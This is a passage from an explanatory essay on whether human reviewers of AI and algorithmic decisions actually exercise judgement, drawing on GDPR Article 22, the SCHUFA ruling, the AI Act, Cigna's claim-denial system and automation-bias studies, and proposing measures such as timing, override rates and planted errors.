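The security training company PentesterLab (2026) recommends watching candidates work through a problem on a shared screen, including how they notice and correct their own mistakes. PentesterLab sells a product for this and claims that no tool can generate such a process. That claim is too strong, because models can describe wrong turns and corrections. But an interviewer who watches someone work for an hour has much more to judge than a polished answer.

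The main advantage of these methods is that the interviewer doesn't have to accuse anyone. A candidate who cannot explain their own solution has not shown the necessary skill, whether the solution came from a model, a friend or a memorised textbook. Further questions also give an honest but nervous candidate another chance to show what they know.

The client on the footbridge call could likewise ask the engineer to come to the site and show them where the crane would stand. If the engineer can explain how the crane would lift the span in one night, the client has learned what they needed to know about the engineer, whether or not a model wrote the first answer.

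## When the human in the loop only passes on the output

Companies and governments often defend an AI system by saying that a "human in the loop" makes the final decision, meaning that someone must approve or carry out whatever the system proposes. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who thinks too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over its output.

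The defence works if that person stops the bad outputs. Suppose a bank's model wrongly recommends refusing one loan application in twenty. A loan officer who reads the applications and catches four-fifths of these mistakes cuts wrongful refusals to one in a hundred. If another officer clicks "confirm" on everything, they stay at one in twenty. In both cases, the bank can truthfully say that a human made the final decision.

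The claim therefore depends on whether the officer would notice and reject a bad output, which is the test of independent judgement. A relayer can fail that test and still do everything the claim literally requires. For example, the insurance worker who told a customer that burst pipes were covered "all year round" was a human in the loop, because nothing false could reach the customer unless the worker said it.

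A human who only passes on outputs can even make things worse. The bank may test its model less carefully because it believes somebody is checking its outputs, and when a customer complains, the officer may take the blame as a "moral crumple zone".

The same claim came up over the war on Iran in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports partly blame over-reliance on AI, though Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, the model had in that strike.

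### What counts as a human decision under the GDPR

European law has dealt with nominal human involvement for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards, such as a right to have a human step in.

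Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying somebody to click "confirm". The authorities said the human's part must be more than a "token gesture", and the human needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part was little more than "a purely symbolic act".

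The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a longer chain in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind this, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't have the formula.

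The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another decide, and nobody would have to explain the result to OQ. The ruling relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding made the score a decision. The same score could be mere advice at a bank whose staff often lend to people with low scores.

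The ruling fits relaying well because it is based on what determined the outcome rather than who announced it. FTC staff took a similar approach when they examined how soundboard workers actually handled calls. An employer who rejects nearly every candidate interview software flags for cheating is in a similar position to the banks, even if a recruiter signs each rejection.

The court did not say how closely a lender must follow the score to count as relying on it "strongly". A lender that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 is clearly covered, but one that follows it in 80 might argue that its staff decide. Article 22 covers only decisions about a person that have serious effects. It does not apply to the engineer's answer about the footbridge, and probably not to a sentence about burst pipes, though it might apply if the insurer later let software reject the claim.

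Article 22 may change, but the current text applies until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a new one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of a package of reforms, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that a May draft by the member states restored the "right not to be subject" wording and so kept the approach in SCHUFA. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package in October, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027.

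### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own information should have led them to reject it.

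Article 14 does not apply yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments did not change the article's wording.

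The list of sensitive uses includes software that evaluates job candidates, scores borrowers or monitors exams for cheating. In insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so Article 14 would not help the worker on the burst-pipe call.

Being aware of a bias is also a weak defence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places most of the duty on the system's provider, although automation bias also depends on the workplace. A provider can put a warning on every screen, but the bank decides how many applications an officer must get through each morning. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify how much time they should have for each case.

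### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known case of review in name only involves Cigna, a large American health insurer, and software much simpler than a language model. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. One of Cigna's own doctors signed a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary".

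In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation working with The Capitol Forum, reported how such letters came about. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests it accepted for each illness. Software picked out claims that did not match the list, and Cigna's doctors rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Company documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

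Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care, since the reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that having doctors review each one would be inefficient. He has a point about clear mismatches, since a doctor adds little to a rule that is right every time.

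But the rule was wrong about van Terheyden, and the doctor who signed the refusal didn't catch the mistake. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without the test. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal, so it would seldom hear about its mistakes.

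Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PXDX, because Cigna had provided evidence that their claims never went through it and those plaintiffs had offered none in reply (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) notes that the judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits, and denies that PXDX is an "algorithm".

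The other three plaintiffs could still argue that using PXDX breached Cigna's duties to them. Courthouse News reports that the judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint and did not rule on whether Cigna had done anything wrong. No court has yet decided whether 1.2 seconds can count as a review. According to the *Joint Stipulation* both sides filed in August 2026, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were coordinating witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut.

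Since January 2025, California law has required a qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, taking into account the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This is better than a rule that requires only a doctor's signature, because it specifies what the doctor has to consider.

### How many cases a reviewer can check

Arithmetic can show whether a reviewer has time to check every case. If *n* cases arrive each hour and a real check takes *m* minutes, the reviewer can check at most a fraction 60 / (*n* × *m*) of them. A loan officer who gets 20 applications an hour and needs six minutes to check each one can check at most 60 / (20 × 6), or half, of them. The officer has to pass on the rest unchecked or fall behind.

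Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, a rate of 3,000 an hour. If a doctor needs five minutes to open a file and compare it with the policy, they can check 12 claims an hour, or 0.4 per cent of that number. The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Checking them properly would have taken 25,000 hours.

Even if one minute were enough instead of five, the share would still be only 2 per cent. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else in those roughly 320 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

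An organisation can improve these figures without hiring more people. Software that shows the reviewer the relevant page makes each check faster, as the law firm's platform did in the Toshiba trial by linking answers to their sources. But the reviewer may then see only what the software has found, and miss something like the exclusion for empty homes.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest cases, if somebody can identify them in advance, or check a random sample. Checking 300 random denials at five minutes each would take 25 hours. If 30 were wrong, Cigna could estimate that about 10 per cent of all its denials were wrong, give or take three or four percentage points. Checking a sample would not have helped most of the patients directly, but it would have shown whether the list was fit to use.

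A live relayer is worse off than the formula suggests, because each answer in a conversation has its own deadline. A loan officer who finishes an easy application in one minute can spend eleven on the next, but an insurance worker who saves ten seconds on a greeting can't use them to look up an exclusion half an hour later.

### What reviewers miss

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors justify flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wanted to require agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and to submit that evidence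 to public review.

Experiments on automation bias support his pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in only 20 per cent of cases, and even the most experienced were correct in only 46 per cent.

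In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI each worked through six written cases. One group could consult correct suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 73 per cent. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show how much the training helped, but it clearly did not fully protect them from the planted errors.

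Reviewers may also get worse as models improve. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in pictures that looked like X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who checks a model that is nearly always right is also looking for something rare, and will tend to stop looking carefully.

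Nobody could get hurt in any of these tests. A radiologist with a real patient may be more careful, but will usually also be busier.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

The best evidence for live AI advice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI published a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which used an OpenAI model to review their notes during the visit and give feedback. A green light meant the tool had flagged no problems, a yellow light meant there was advice the clinician could choose to open, and a red light meant the clinician had to view the advice before continuing. Clinicians could reject any of the advice.

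Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in this result, and patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say that they felt better. But the study was large and took place in ordinary clinics, and it shows that people can use a model's advice during a conversation and do better work.

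The conditions were very different from those at Cigna or on the burst-pipe call.

| | Penda clinician | Cigna doctor | Worker on the burst-pipe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The rest of the visit | 1.2 seconds on average | About three seconds |
| Skill and knowledge | Trained, and had just talked to the patient | Trained, but had not opened the file | Three weeks in the job, and did not know about the exclusion |
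| Freedom to refuse | Could reject any advice | Could in principle, but a monthly scorecard tracked how many cases each doctor cleared | Lost points for leaving the script |
| Who went first | The clinician | The software | The model |

The last row may matter most. At Penda, the clinician wrote down their own view, and the model then checked it for mistakes. If the model's output didn't help, the patient still had the clinician's judgement. A relayer has no view for the model to check, so if the model is wrong, there is no other judgement to rely on.

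Being free to refuse a tool's advice isn't enough either. At first, Penda's clinicians often left the tool's most serious warnings unresolved, and Penda had to coach them and track whether they responded. The study measured overall errors, not how often clinicians rejected bad advice, so it doesn't contradict the trial in Pakistan, since a tool can prevent more mistakes than it causes even if its users seldom notice the ones it causes.

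### If the model is better than the reviewer

Some people will reply that rubber-stamping a model's output is harmless, or even desirable, when the model is more accurate than the person, and there is good evidence for this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better one, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, so adding a person probably now makes the results worse on more tasks.

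A bank whose model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers can defend the model by publishing its error rate, which lets anyone ask how the bank measured it. But if the officers confirm every decision the model makes, the bank should not also count them as a safeguard. An organisation that relies on a person in the loop as a safeguard should have to show what that person adds.

People add most when they know something the model doesn't. The loan officer can ring an applicant and learn that a missing payslip is in the post, and the engineer knows about the delivery date. A reviewer who sees only the model's output and the data it used can add much less, unless they are better than the model at interpreting that information.

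A human can also be useful without improving accuracy. Someone who is refused a loan or loses a job may want to explain their side to a person, and somebody has to be able to switch off a system that suddenly starts refusing everyone. One person can do this for thousands of cases without signing off on each one.

### Signs of real oversight

An outsider can test whether a reviewer is really reviewing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. Six signs are worth measuring, and an organisation could measure most of them using records it already keeps.

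| Sign | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds between the output appearing and the reviewer approving it | A slow reviewer may be making tea, and an expert may need only a moment |
| Access to the evidence | How often the reviewer opens the file or the source | Opening a file is not reading it |
| Competence | How well the reviewer does similar cases without the model | A skilled reviewer may not use the skill when the queue is long |
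| Authority to refuse | What happened to the last few people who refused | There may be no cases to look at, because nobody has dared |
| Rate of changed decisions | Share of outputs that reviewers alter or reject | A low rate may just mean that the model is good |
| Planted errors | Share of deliberate mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |

The first four measures can show that oversight is missing, but they can't prove that it is working. If a doctor spends 1.2 seconds on a claim and never opens the file, that is enough to show that oversight is missing. But a doctor who spends ten minutes on the claim with the file open may still have believed the software from the start.

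Competence needs regular testing because it can fade. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, Polish doctors searching the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer found at least one in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. A few months afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is a good reason not to assume that expert reviewers keep their skills.

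The rate at which people change a system's decisions is easy to collect, but it means little unless somebody also measures how often the system is wrong. In Poland, a government system sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. That would be fine if the system had been wrong equally rarely, but this is hard to believe of software that sorted people using a short questionnaire.

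A high override rate is no better by itself. The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges overrode a bail algorithm's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. Those judges were certainly using their own judgement, but unevenly, so an organisation should look at which decisions its reviewers change as well as how many.

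Planted errors come closest to the test of independent judgement because they show directly whether a reviewer rejects a bad output. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. A bank could mix fake applications with real ones and remove the fakes before they took effect. The planted errors should resemble those the model makes. They should also be rare, because Wolfe's results suggest that a reviewer who sees one in every five cases will be more alert than usual.

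When errors are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough of them for a reliable estimate. If a bank plants 60 errors over several months and its officers catch 45, their catch rate is 75 per cent, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. The model makes a mistake in one application in 20, so if officers miss a quarter of these, an estimated one application in 80 goes wrong (5 per cent × 25 per cent). If the officers caught only three of the 60 planted errors, about one application in 21 would still go wrong, and the bank would have little reason to cite the officers as a safeguard.
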